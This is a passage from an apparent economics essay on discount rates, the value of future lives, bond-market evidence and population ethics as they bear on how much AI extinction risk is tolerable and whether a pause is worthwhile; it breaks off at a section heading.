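The consumption discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which an extra dollar of consumption loses value. The standard formula for it goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey.

Under the utility function used so far, one more dollar adds c^(−γ) to utility. If consumption grows at rate g, it will be e^(gt) times as high in t years, and an extra dollar will then add only e^(−γgt) times as much utility as it does now. Pure time preference reduces this by a further factor of e^(−ρt). Multiplying the two gives

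e^(−ρt) × e^(−γgt) = e^(−(ρ + γg)t),

so the dollar loses value at a yearly rate of

r = ρ + γg.

This example and those below use ρ = 1 percent and γ = 2 unless they give other values. They are arithmetic on the formulas, with growth compounding continuously. Growth of 2 percent gives a discount rate of 5 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 61 percent. A million dollars in ten years is worth about $607,000 today in the first case and about $2,200 in the second. After ten years of 30 percent growth, people consume 20 times as much as now, so an extra dollar adds one four-hundredth as much to their utility.

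Thirty percent a year is a common benchmark for explosive growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches similar rates by assuming that, once machines do all the work, output could grow almost as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20 to 30 percent a year.

The rule makes the money postponed by a pause look much less important. Suppose AI would raise growth to 30 percent starting today, and a pause holds growth at 2 percent for one more year before the same boom begins. In ten years, people would consume 15 times as much as now instead of 20 times. For someone who now consumes $40,000 a year, that is a loss of $196,000 in that year alone. Discounted at 5 percent, that loss is worth $119,000 today. But that person would still be very rich, so the lost utility is equivalent to losing only about $580 now.

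Over all future years, the delay reduces welfare by about as much as losing 0.9 of a year's consumption today, or $36,000 a person. About three-quarters of that loss falls in the first five years, before people have become very rich. The loss is still serious, but it is far smaller than the totals from adding up lost output.

### Why lives are different

An extra dollar is worth less to people in a richer future because they already have more dollars. They don't have more lives, so the same argument does not apply to a year of life. An analyst who holds VSL at today's level and discounts it at r will therefore undervalue future lives, and the error is enormous if growth is explosive.

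The correct method has two steps. First convert the future year of life into dollars of its own time, using the higher value that richer people put on their lives. Then discount those dollars. With today's consumption as 1, the result is

e^(−rt) × v(c) × c = e^(−ρt) × u(c),

where c is consumption in year t. The discount rate contains γg because an extra dollar matters less to richer people. The dollar value of a year of life rises for the same reason, so the two effects nearly cancel. Growth then matters only because a year of life is somewhat better when people are richer.

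With γ = 2, Jones has v(c) = 7c − 1. After ten years of 30 percent growth, c is 20.1 and v is about 140. A year of life is then worth 140 times that year's consumption, or about 2,800 years of today's consumption, which is $112 million. Discounting at 61 percent reduces this to 6.3 years of today's consumption, slightly more than the 6 that a year of life is worth now. If the VSL stayed unchanged, the discounted value would be 0.013 years of today's consumption, or about $540.

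| Growth for ten years | r | $1 million in ten years | A year of life in ten years, VSL unchanged | A year of life in ten years, correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | $607,000 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 21% | $122,000 | 0.73 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 61% | $2,200 | 0.013 | 6.3 |

The last two columns are in years of today's consumption. In the bottom row, the mistaken method undervalues life by a factor of more than 450. It would assign almost no value to preventing extinction ten years from now, and the more powerful the analyst expected AI to be, the lower that value would be.

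Raising the VSL in proportion to income only partly fixes this. In the bottom row it gives 0.27 instead of the correct 6.3, because with γ = 2 the dollar value of life has to rise roughly with the square of income. Under logarithmic utility it comes much closer, giving 5.4 instead of 8.1. So the curvature in the discount rate and the growth of the VSL have to come from the same utility function. An analyst who combines a high γ in the discount rate with a slowly rising VSL will undercount deaths.

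### When nobody knows how fast growth will be

Nobody knows whether growth will be 2 percent or 30. Suppose the odds are even, and whichever rate comes up lasts. It is tempting to average the two discount rates, 5 and 61 percent, and use 33. But the quantity to average is the value of the future dollar, since that is what the investor or planner cares about. In ten years it is worth 61 cents if growth is slow and 0.2 cents if growth is fast, or about 30 cents on average. The single rate that turns a dollar into 30 cents over ten years is 11.9 percent. Economists call this the certainty-equivalent rate:

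R(t) = −(1/t) × ln(½e^(−0.05t) + ½e^(−0.61t)).

The certainty-equivalent discount rate falls as the horizon lengthens, to 7.3 percent over thirty years, and approaches 5 percent in the very long run. The fast-growth case soon contributes almost nothing to the average present value of future consumption, so the slow-growth case determines how that average falls from then on.

Martin Weitzman made this argument in 1998 in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. In 2004 Christian Gollier showed that the same kind of reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion if it is applied to the future value of a dollar invested now instead of the present value of a future dollar. At 5 percent, a dollar invested now becomes $1.65 in ten years, and at 61 percent it becomes $446. The average is $224, which corresponds to a rate of 54 percent. Over longer periods this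 rate rises towards 61 percent, the highest possible rate.

| Horizon | Averaging present values (Weitzman) | Averaging future values (Gollier) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 29.1% | 36.9% |
| 10 years | 11.9% | 54.1% |
| 30 years | 7.3% | 58.7% |
| 100 years | 5.7% | 60.3% |

The two economists settled the puzzle together in 2010. Averaging future values treats a dollar as equally useful in both futures, but after ten years it is worth 270 times as much to people in the slow-growing economy as to people in the fast-growing one. If each outcome is weighted by how much a dollar is worth to people in it, both methods give the declining rate. The decline depends on the uncertainty persisting. If a new coin toss set the growth rate every year, good and bad years would tend to even out, and the discount rate would be 29.1 percent at every horizon.

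A version of the Ramsey rule has a term for this kind of caution. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give it for growth that follows a bell curve:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ²,

where g is now average growth and σ is its standard deviation. The last term is the precautionary one. People who might turn out poor want something in reserve, so a future dollar is worth more to them. If growth varies by 2 percentage points around its average, as it might in an ordinary economy, the term lowers r by less than a tenth of a point. For the toss between 2 and 30 percent, σ is 14 points and the term is 3.9 points, which lowers the rate from 33 to 29.1 percent, the same as the one-year figure in the table.

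The 11.9 percent rate applies only to payments that arrive in ten years regardless of what happens to growth. Suppose a million dollars will arrive in ten years only if AI makes growth explosive. That payment is worth about $1,100 today, because people would already be rich when they received it. Discounting its expected value of $500,000 at 11.9 percent would wrongly give $152,000. Most of the income that a pause would postpone would also arrive only if growth became explosive.

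### Choices that change the growth path

The Ramsey rule gives the value of one more dollar on a fixed growth path. That is enough to evaluate a bridge or a vaccination programme, which barely changes the rest of the economy. But a decision about frontier AI may determine which growth path the economy takes, in which case there is no single discount rate to use.

Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 30 percent. In ten years, someone who now consumes $40,000 a year would consume $755,000 more that year than without AI. This extra consumption is worth $458,000 today at the slow economy's discount rate of 5 percent, but $1,700 at the fast economy's rate of 61 percent. The gain in utility is worth about $28,000 today. Both rates are far off because the first extra dollar goes to someone only slightly richer than people are now, while the last goes to someone who already consumes 20 times as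 much as people do now.

The solution is to leave dollars until the end. For each path, work out the utility of every year, multiply it by the chance that people are still alive to enjoy it, reduce it for time preference and add up the years:

W = ∫ S(t) × e^(−ρt) × u(c(t)) dt.

S(t) is the chance of surviving to year t. The path with the higher W is better, and dividing the difference in W by the utility of a dollar today converts it into today's money. The calculation doesn't need a separate dollar value for extinction, because extinction risk lowers S(t) in every later year. Jones's model of the one-time gamble works the same way, so his cut-offs don't depend on a choice of r. The consumption discount rate is still useful for smaller decisions on a given path, such as whether to spend money on safety research this year or next.

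### What governments and experts use

Official guidance on discounting assumes growth close to its historical rate. In the United States, the White House's Circular A-4 guides federal agencies in comparing the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version calls for two discount rates, 3 percent for effects on consumption and 7 percent for effects on investment. In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2 percent. The change was to apply to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023).

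President Trump's Executive Order 14192 soon revoked the revision and restored the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The discount rates that the White House budget office published in March 2026 are for leases and cost-effectiveness studies, not regulatory analysis (OMB 2026). The rates for regulations are therefore 3 and 7 percent again. A million dollars in thirty years is worth $552,000 today at 2 percent, $412,000 at 3 percent and $131,000 at 7 percent.

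The UK Treasury's *Green Book* derives its discount rate from the Ramsey rule. The 2022 edition multiplies growth of 2 percent by a γ of 1 and adds time preference of 1.5 percent, which includes an allowance for catastrophes. This gives 3.5 percent for the first thirty years, after which the rate falls in steps to 1 percent for the very distant future. For risks to life and health, the rate starts at 1.5 percent because the Treasury leaves out the part that reflects growing wealth. This avoids most of the error of discounting an unchanged VSL. Circular A-4 uses the same rates for health as for money, so American agencies have to raise the VSL over time to get a similar result.

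Academic opinion is closer to the revoked American figure. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018) surveyed about 200 specialists. They recommended an average long-term rate of 2.3 percent, with a median of 2 percent, and 92 percent of them were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 percent. They expected growth to average 1.7 percent a year, so their agreement does not carry over to an economy that grows at 30 percent.

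An agency that applied Circular A-4 mechanically would badly misjudge a pause. In the example of the extra $755,000, the gain would be valued at $561,000 with the 3 percent rate and $384,000 with the 7 percent rate, when the true figure is $28,000. With an unchanged VSL, a year of life ten years from now would be worth 4.5 or 3.1 years of today's consumption at those rates, instead of 6.3. Both errors make a pause look worse, but overstating the lost income is by far the larger one.

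### What real interest rates suggest

Financial markets have their own version of the Ramsey rule. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and some will want to borrow. Lenders can then charge more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise. People who expect to be dead soon have little reason to save either. A yearly extinction hazard works like extra time preference, so the market version is

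r = ρ + h + γg.

Chow and his co-authors conclude that investors who expected transformative AI would push up long-term real interest rates, whether they thought it would enrich people or kill them. With logarithmic utility and ρ at 1 percent, the real rate is 2 percent when growth is 1 percent and 31 percent when growth is 30 percent. Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth may raise or lower them, while extinction risk lowers them.

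Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link between real rates and expected growth in forecasts from 89 countries, and when they used new patents as a source of unexpected news about growth. This is decent evidence for ordinary changes in growth, but no country in such data has sustained 30 percent annual growth for decades, so the predicted 31 percent is an extrapolation from the theory.

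Real interest rates have risen far from their lows in the Covid recession. The yield on 30-year Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds that protect the holder from inflation, reached 3.05 percent in mid-July 2026. Real Investment Advice (2026) notes that this was the highest since the Treasury reintroduced 30-year TIPS in 2010, though still below the peak of 4.40 percent between 1998 and 2001. In September the Treasury sold 10-year TIPS at a yield of 2.653 percent, the highest since 2008, according to a Chinese-language report by Yang, *Winning Yield on US 10-Year TIPS Is the Highest since the 2008 Crisis*. Klein, of the economics newsletter *The Overshoot*, notes that real rates also rose in the productivity boom of the 1990s, and from a higher starting point.

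These yields are far below 31 percent. In the forum post where they first made their argument, Chow and colleagues explained low long-term rates by saying that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. In March 2026 Halperin still inferred from the bond market that investors had no great confidence in explosive growth within the next 20 years, though he said that a rise to 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in interest rates (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*).

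But the rate is 31 percent only if investors are certain that growth will be explosive. If they think it is possible, Weitzman's averaging applies to bonds too, and yields rise much less. Suppose there is a chance p that money will have lost nearly all its value to the holder by the time a bond matures, because AI has either killed everyone or made everyone immensely rich. A bond with a single payment after T years then has to yield about −ln(1 − p)/T more each year.

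| Chance that money is nearly worthless to the holder at maturity | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The 10-year yield is good evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI soon. A one-in-four chance of it would add more than the entire September yield, so the rate without AI would have to be negative. The 30-year yield is much weaker evidence. A one-in-four chance would account for about a third of it, leaving an unremarkable 2 percent for everything else. Long-term yields therefore suggest that investors are not nearly certain of transformative AI by mid-century, but they are consistent with investors considering it a serious possibility.

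### Reasons why rates might stay low

Growth could also be explosive without raising real interest rates. Chow and colleagues accept that this would happen if new products kept extra money as valuable as ever, as Trammell suggests. It would also happen if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's. Extinction risk would still raise rates in either case.

These exceptions matter for a pause as well as for bonds. If new products keep money valuable, the 61 percent discount rate is wrong too, and the income that a pause postpones is worth far more than $580 on the $196,000. Someone who uses this argument to explain away low interest rates cannot also dismiss the lost income as trivial to people who will be rich.

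Another reply is that interest rates can stay low during an economic boom if most of the gains go to the owners of AI companies. Other people, fearing for their wages, may want somewhere safe to put their savings, and their demand for safe bonds can hold rates down. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

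A year earlier, Maresca (2025) found in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that expecting transformative AI could raise interest rates substantially. In that model, a household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. The same economist can thus get either result by changing how wealth and risk enter the model, so it is hard to infer investors' expectations directly from bond yields.

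Weak spending could have a similar effect. In a simulation from the Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026*, AI firms replace so many workers that too few customers are left to justify further investment. Real rates rise at first and then fall below their starting level. In the bank's other scenarios, where AI permanently speeds up growth, real rates end up higher.

### How yields react to new AI models

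Bond yields have so far fallen on news of faster AI progress, though they should rise if such news makes investors expect explosive growth or extinction. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. At some maturities, long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and they were still lower six weeks later.

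To separate good news about AI progress from bad, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. For 17 of the releases, the forecast date for general AI moved closer and yields clearly fell. For the other 13, the date moved further away and the change in yields was too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern held after checks for economic news and central bank meetings, which makes coincidence less likely.

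This is awkward to interpret in the standard model. With γ = 2, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. We cannot tell from bond prices whether the extreme outcome is wonderful or terrible. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) explain in *Pricing Transformative AI* that "doom" and "bliss" affect yields identically because both make financial assets irrelevant to their owners.

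If the effects of all 30 releases add up, investors cut either their growth forecasts by about 1.5 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by nearly 3 points. The cut in growth would eliminate most of normal US growth. The cut in the chance of doom or bliss would mean that, before ChatGPT, investors put that chance at 3 percent or more every year. Both are hard to believe, so the simple model probably leaves out something important. Andrews and Farboodi list several possible omissions, including Maresca's unequal gains, extra saving by the wealthy, and the hope that AI will increase tax revenue and make government debt safer.

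AI news also doesn't explain why real rates are higher than in 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would remain once temporary shocks had passed. Four estimates of this rate have risen about 1 percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021, mostly by the end of 2023. Across the three-day windows around 26 AI release dates, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and the rest remains unexplained.

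Christensen and Rudebusch allow for the possibility that three days is too short for investors to work out what a new model means, and that beliefs about AI spread gradually through company results and everyday use. Their data stop in September 2025, a year before the 10-year yield reached its highest level since 2008. Investors may have changed their minds since then, but we cannot tell from higher yields alone whether AI is the reason. An analyst who assumes 30 percent growth after a pause therefore cannot take the discount rate from a market yield of about 3 percent, which mostly reflects investors' expectations of a much more ordinary future.

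## How impatience changes the tolerable risk

Pure time preference reduces the value of both later money and later years of life, whereas the growth term in the Ramsey rule mainly affects money. With 30 percent growth and γ = 2, raising the rate of pure time preference, ρ, from 0.1 to 3 percent moves the discount rate on money only from 60.1 to 63 percent. The same change cuts the value of an endless run of equally good years from 1,000 years to 33, so economists who use nearly the same discount rate for money can disagree thirtyfold about the size of the loss from extinction.

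A higher ρ shrinks both the benefits of AI and the loss from extinction. The tolerable risk depends on which shrinks more, so impatience does not necessarily justify accepting more risk from AI.

### Whether later lives should count for less

Frank Ramsey thought that ρ should be zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and put it down to a weak imagination. He seems to have been more relaxed about discounting in an earlier after-dinner talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favour the explanation that the talk was about his personal discount rate and the paper about a public one. The distinction is useful because people who prefer their own pleasures early harm only themselves,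 while a planner with the same preference gives less weight to people who live later.

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government came close to Ramsey's view. It set ρ at 0.1 percent, and only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out.

The main argument for setting ρ to zero is impartiality, since curing a headache does as much good in one year as in another. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, adds the case of Sarah, who could live either in this century or in the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected. A planner with a positive ρ may still prefer that she live in this century.

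However, a ρ of zero can require very large sacrifices. Greaves reports a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which people would have to save more than two-thirds of their income for descendants who will be richer than they are. This is a good objection to combining a ρ of zero with a low γ. But a higher γ also avoids the problem, because it reduces the value of making rich descendants richer, so the objection does not show that later lives count for less.

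Another argument is that governments should respect people's preferences, and people are impatient. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which the average discount rate was about 33 percent a year. Hardly anyone would set government policy using that rate, under which a death ten years from now would matter about a thirtieth as much as a death today.

Nordhaus (2006) makes the strongest case for a substantial ρ in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*. He argues that a model of the economy should match what people actually save and earn. If capital returns 5 percent and consumption grows at 2 percent, the Ramsey rule requires ρ + 2γ = 5, which gives a ρ of 3 percent under logarithmic utility. Stern used logarithmic utility with a ρ of 0.1 percent. Nordhaus calculates that these assumptions would justify paying 15 percent of a year's world consumption today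 to remove a flaw in the climate that would cost 0.01 percent of output every year from 2200 onwards.

He also objects that a near-zero ρ makes present decisions far too sensitive to guesses about the distant future. This applies to AI as well, because nobody can estimate its extinction risk to within a tenth of a percentage point. With a constant population and ρ at 0.1 percent, a rise of a tenth of a point in the estimated risk is equivalent to each person losing a year of life, or about six years' consumption. With ρ at 3 percent, it is equivalent to each person losing 12 days of life.

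But the return on capital determines only the sum of ρ and the growth term. Nordhaus finds that a ρ of 0.1 percent with a γ of 2.25 fits the data as well as a ρ of 3 percent with a γ of 1. In his climate model, the two pairs give almost the same carbon price, $17 and $20 a ton, while Stern's pair gives $159. His climate policy therefore hardly depends on how the sum is split between ρ and the growth term.

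The tolerable extinction risk depends greatly on how the discount rate is split between impatience (ρ) and the curvature of utility (γ). In Jones's second model, with 10 percent growth, a constant population and v = 6, the risk cut-off is 29 percent if ρ is 3 percent and utility is logarithmic (γ = 1), but 0.36 percent if ρ is 0.1 percent and γ is 2.25 (both calculated from Jones's formulas). The split matters because ρ determines how much future is at stake, while γ determines how much growth can improve it. A carbon price compares money at different dates, so it depends mostly on the sum of ρ and γ times the growth rate. Market returns also reflect that sum, so we cannot use them to determine which of the two cut-offs is right.

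The value of ρ also depends on which return it is chosen to match. Quiggin (2007), in *Discounting the future, yet again*, points out that high-grade bonds have returned only 1 or 2 percent on average, much less than shares. With a return of 1.5 percent, growth of 2 percent and logarithmic utility, ρ is −0.5 percent, so welfare would count for more the later it came.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans advised against choosing ρ before seeing what it implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with a simple economy that depends on exhaustible resources. There, a positive ρ makes it optimal to let consumption fall towards zero, while a ρ of zero lets it grow forever. For AI, the implications to check are the cut-offs.

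### When the gains come early

Jones's formula is simplest when AI brings infinite consumption at once and leaves death rates unchanged:

δ* = [1/(1 + (γ − 1)v)] × [1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/D)].

Here g₀ is growth without AI, and D is the effective discount rate (ρ minus the birth rate plus the death rate). With γ = 2 and v = 6, the first factor is the remaining seventh of possible utility, and the second is the share of that seventh that ordinary growth would not deliver. The table uses 2 percent for g₀. The figures of 7.1, 4.9 and 3.1 percent are Jones's, and the others follow from his formulas.

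| Effective discount rate, D | δ* with infinite consumption at once | δ* with 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.2% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

A patient planner accepts less risk because ordinary growth would eventually make people almost as well off as infinite consumption would. Getting there sooner is worth at most 50 points of utility, however patient the planner is, or about eight years of life at today's 6 points a year. The possible loss grows without limit as D falls. A future at the utility ceiling is worth 350 points when D is 2 percent and 7,000 when it is 0.1 percent.

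With 10 percent growth, greater impatience raises the tolerable risk only up to a point. The cut-off peaks at 5.7 percent when D is about 5 percent, then falls to 5.1 percent when D is 10 percent. Even fast growth takes years to make people rich, and a very impatient planner cares little about gains that far away.

### When the gains come late

Jones gets the opposite result when AI also halves the death rate. With infinite consumption, his lower discounting raises the cut-off from 30 to 91 percent when γ = 2, and from 27 to 91 percent when γ = 3.

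This jump is so large because Jones fixes the birth rate, so halving the death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point a year faster forever. In the low-discounting case, he sets ρ 0.45 percentage points below the birth rate. D is then 0.55 percent without AI but only 0.05 percent with it, because faster population growth almost cancels out the discounting. An endless run of equally good years is therefore worth 182 years without AI and 2,000 with it.

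Half of those 2,000 years' worth of welfare would come more than 1,380 years from now. The 91 percent figure therefore holds only if birth and death rates stay fixed for longer than any country has kept population records. If ρ were another 0.05 percentage points lower, the future with AI would have infinite value, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

Jones offers a second example to show that the fixed birth rate is unimportant. In it, the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives for a fixed number of years, and the planner does not discount. Doubling the lifespan eventually doubles the population, but only once, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent to achieve this. A planner who counts only people now alive, with ρ = 0, would accept nearly the same risk, 52 percent, in the case of infinite consumption and γ = 2. The example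 shows that patience can justify a large risk for longer lives, but it does not support the figure of 91 percent.

Even the 50 percent figure holds only if nobody would ever find the medicine without AI. If ordinary research would double lifespans a century later, AI's advantage would last about a century, while extinction would still eliminate an endless, undiscounted future. The tolerable risk would then fall almost to zero. A patient decision-maker would therefore take the gamble only if people would otherwise never get the gain.

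Bostrom's choice between launching superintelligence now and never also offers late gains, so impatience lowers the cut-off there too. If m₀ and m₁ are the death rates without and with superintelligence, discounting changes his result to

δ* = 1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ).

The yearly death rates are 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. Bostrom does not include the chance of dying in the discount rate, ρ, because the death rates already cover it. The 97 percent cut-off applies to people who care as much about a year in the distant future as about next year. If ρ is 3 percent, the 1,400 years are worth 33 and the 40 years are worth 18, so the cut-off falls to 44 percent. It is 61 percent if ρ is 1.5 percent and 32 percent if ρ is 5 percent. At the 33 percent a year found in experiments, it would be 7 percent.

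### The timing of gains and losses

In all these results, a higher ρ raises the tolerable risk if AI's gains come sooner, on average, than the welfare put at risk, and lowers it if they come later. If the timing is the same, as in Jones's first model, ρ cancels out. The rule is exact for small changes in ρ if the average gives each year its discounted weight. The dates below are calculated from the two models, with γ = 2 for Jones.

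| Choice | Average date of AI's gains | Average date of the welfare at risk | Effect of a higher ρ on δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: infinite consumption, D = 2% | 25 years | 50 years | Raises it |
| Jones: 10% growth, D = 2% | 33 years | 51 years | Raises it |
| Jones: infinite consumption and half the death rate | 100 years | 67 years | Lowers it |
| Bostrom: now or never, ρ = 3% | 51 years | 33 years | Lowers it |

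Bostrom's model of when to launch shows both effects. If life after AI is longer but no better, people lose little in the near future by waiting. They live the years they would have lived anyway, and those who die before the launch lose centuries of life that were mostly far in the future. Launching risks those near-term years, so impatient people prefer to wait.

If life after AI is also much better, people go without the improvement for each year they wait. That loss begins at once, so impatient people want to launch sooner. Suppose safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year. Bostrom's formula gives the highest risk at which launching immediately is best. If life is no better after AI, raising ρ from zero to 3 percent lowers this limit from 19 to 15 percent. If life becomes twice as good, the same change raises the limit from 19 to 25 percent. Impatience begins to raise the limit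 when life after AI is about 23 percent better than life now.

We therefore can't infer how patient people are from whether they want to pause or launch. Two people with the same ρ can draw opposite conclusions from it if one hopes mainly for extra centuries of life and the other hopes mainly for a better life next year.

### Extinction as a reason for impatience

A yearly extinction hazard discounts the future just as ρ does. Stern's hazard of 0.1 percent a year amounts to a 9.5 percent chance of extinction within a century. If that rate persisted, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

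Whether the hazard ever ends matters a great deal for AI. A hazard of 1 percent a year that stops after 40 years leaves every later year with 67 percent of its weight. If the same hazard never stops, a year a century from now keeps 37 percent of its weight, and a year a millennium from now keeps 0.005 percent. Adding a temporary danger to ρ as if it were permanent would remove most of the weight of the future that a pause is meant to protect.

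In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner compare extinction with ordinary death. For people who care only about themselves, the two are equally good reasons for impatience. But people who care about their descendants can expect births to make up for deaths. In a constant population, this removes ordinary death from the planner's discount rate, but extinction remains because no number of births can make up for it. From this they argue that fear of extinction makes people less willing to pay to prevent it. They make one exception, for measures that people believe would work, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI.

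The exception is larger than it sounds. The table shows how many discounted years of life three kinds of measure would be worth to each person if the population is constant, every year is equally good and ρ is 1 percent. The figures come from the standard formula 1/(ρ + h).

| Yearly extinction hazard, h | End the hazard | Halve it | Cut it by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1 | 4.3 | 9.1 |
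| 1% | 50 | 16.7 | 2.6 |
| 2% | 66.7 | 16.7 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 90.9 | 7.6 | 0.08 |

The paradox holds in the last column. A small, fixed cut in the hazard is worth less in a more dangerous world, because people will probably not survive long enough to benefit much. Ending the hazard is always worth more when the hazard is larger. Halving it is worth most when the hazard is about 1.4 percent a year.

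Growiec and Prettner theorize that people who fear extinction do less to prevent it, but they offer no evidence of this. If they are right, the fear should weaken support mainly for partial measures. With an extinction risk of 10 percent a year, permanently lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about a month of life to each person, while eliminating it would be worth 91 years.

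## Whether future generations are counted

Pure time preference lowers the weight of later years of life, whoever lives them. Economists also have to decide whether people not yet born count. In the comparison between 40 and 1,400 years of life, this decision alone can move the risk cut-off from 97 percent to 0.1 percent.

### Who counts

The person-affecting view counts only people who already exist. The best argument for it is that someone who never exists loses nothing, because there is nobody to suffer the loss. By this argument, an AI catastrophe would harm the people it killed but not the great-grandchildren they would have had.

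The main difficulty is that the view also removes most reasons to care how later generations live. Bostrom (2003) notes in *Astronomical Waste* that almost any large decision changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so different choices lead to different people. A government that poisoned the soil for the 23rd century would leave nobody living then worse off, because a cleaner policy would have produced other people instead. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The view also has trouble explaining why it is wrong to conceive a child whose life will be nothing but pain, as most people think it is, because that child does not exist yet either. If the pain counts against having the child, it is hard to see why a good life would not count in favour.

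The total view counts every life equally, whenever it begins. The best argument for it is impartiality, since ignoring people's welfare because of when they are born seems as unjustified as ignoring it because of where they are born. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. For people now alive, the first war does nearly as much damage as the second. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction prevents every later generation. Beckstead, Singer and Wage point out that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and that Earth could stay habitable for another billion years.

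Parfit also identified the best-known difficulty with the total view, which is that it ranks a vast population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose lives are excellent. For decisions about AI, a more pressing problem is how much people alive today could have to sacrifice under this view.

Many people would prefer to give future lives some weight, but less than their own, which fits the way people treat their descendants. In Jones's 2025 paper, even a modest weight raised recommended safety spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. But there is no accepted principle for setting the weight, and at any fixed weight above zero, future lives together outweigh present ones if the future is long enough.

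### Adding future lives to the 1,400 years

Bostrom's choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it is easy to extend. Let F be the number of years that future people will live, divided by the number of people alive today. If the population stays constant, F is roughly the number of years humanity has left. Suppose for now that AI does nothing for these later generations, who lose their lives only if the launch kills everyone. Launching then gives (1 − δ)(1,400 + F) years per living person, and never launching gives 40 + F. The cut-off is

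δ* = 1,360/(1,400 + F).

With F at zero, this is 97 percent, as before. With F at 14,000, ten times the lifespan Bostrom expects for one person, it is 8.8 percent. With F at 1.4 million, it is 0.1 percent, and if a population of today's size lasted the whole billion years, it would be about 1 in 735,000.

Giving future lives a reduced weight multiplies F by that weight. Counting them at 1 percent turns 1.4 million years into 14,000 and brings the cut-off back to 8.8 percent. But if there are a billion years to come, a planner who wants a cut-off of 10 percent has to count a future life at about one 80,000th of a present one. Few people would defend that weight as a moral principle. The planner might do better to cap the total value of the future, so that concern for later generations stops growing with their number.

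### Giving AI up or only delaying it

AI might benefit later generations too. Suppose a world with AI could support twice as many people in every future year. Giving up AI for good would then mean losing half of the possible future for certain, and a planner would accept about a 50 percent risk to avoid that. Delaying AI would lose far less, because later generations would still get nearly all of the benefit.

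The last column of the table shows how far a ten-year pause would have to lower a 10 percent extinction risk to be worthwhile. About 22 percent of people now alive would die during the pause, at Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40 a year. This costs about 300 years per living person. Later generations lose only ten years of extra population, or 10 years per living person. (The table is arithmetic on Bostrom's figures, without discounting.)

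| F, in years | δ*, AI or never, later lives unchanged | δ*, AI or never, later population doubled | Fall in risk that justifies a ten-year pause, later population doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | No fall is enough |
| 14,000 | 8.8% | 52% | 1.0 points |
| 1.4 million | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01 points |

In the bottom row, the same planner would accept a 50 percent risk of human extinction rather than give up AI forever, and would wait ten years to lower the risk from 10 to 9.99 percent. Both choices protect the long-term future. The cut-offs above 90 percent that Jones found with low discounting also come from a choice between developing AI and never having it, so they are not an argument against a temporary pause.

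Counting future generations does give a reason to worry about a pause that never ends. With a very large F, a 1 percent chance that the pause became permanent would cancel out about 0.4 points of risk reduction, 40 times as much as the ten-year delay itself would. Someone who gives future people full weight should therefore care much more about whether a pause can end than about whether it lasts five years or fifteen.

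### Bostrom in 2003 and in 2026

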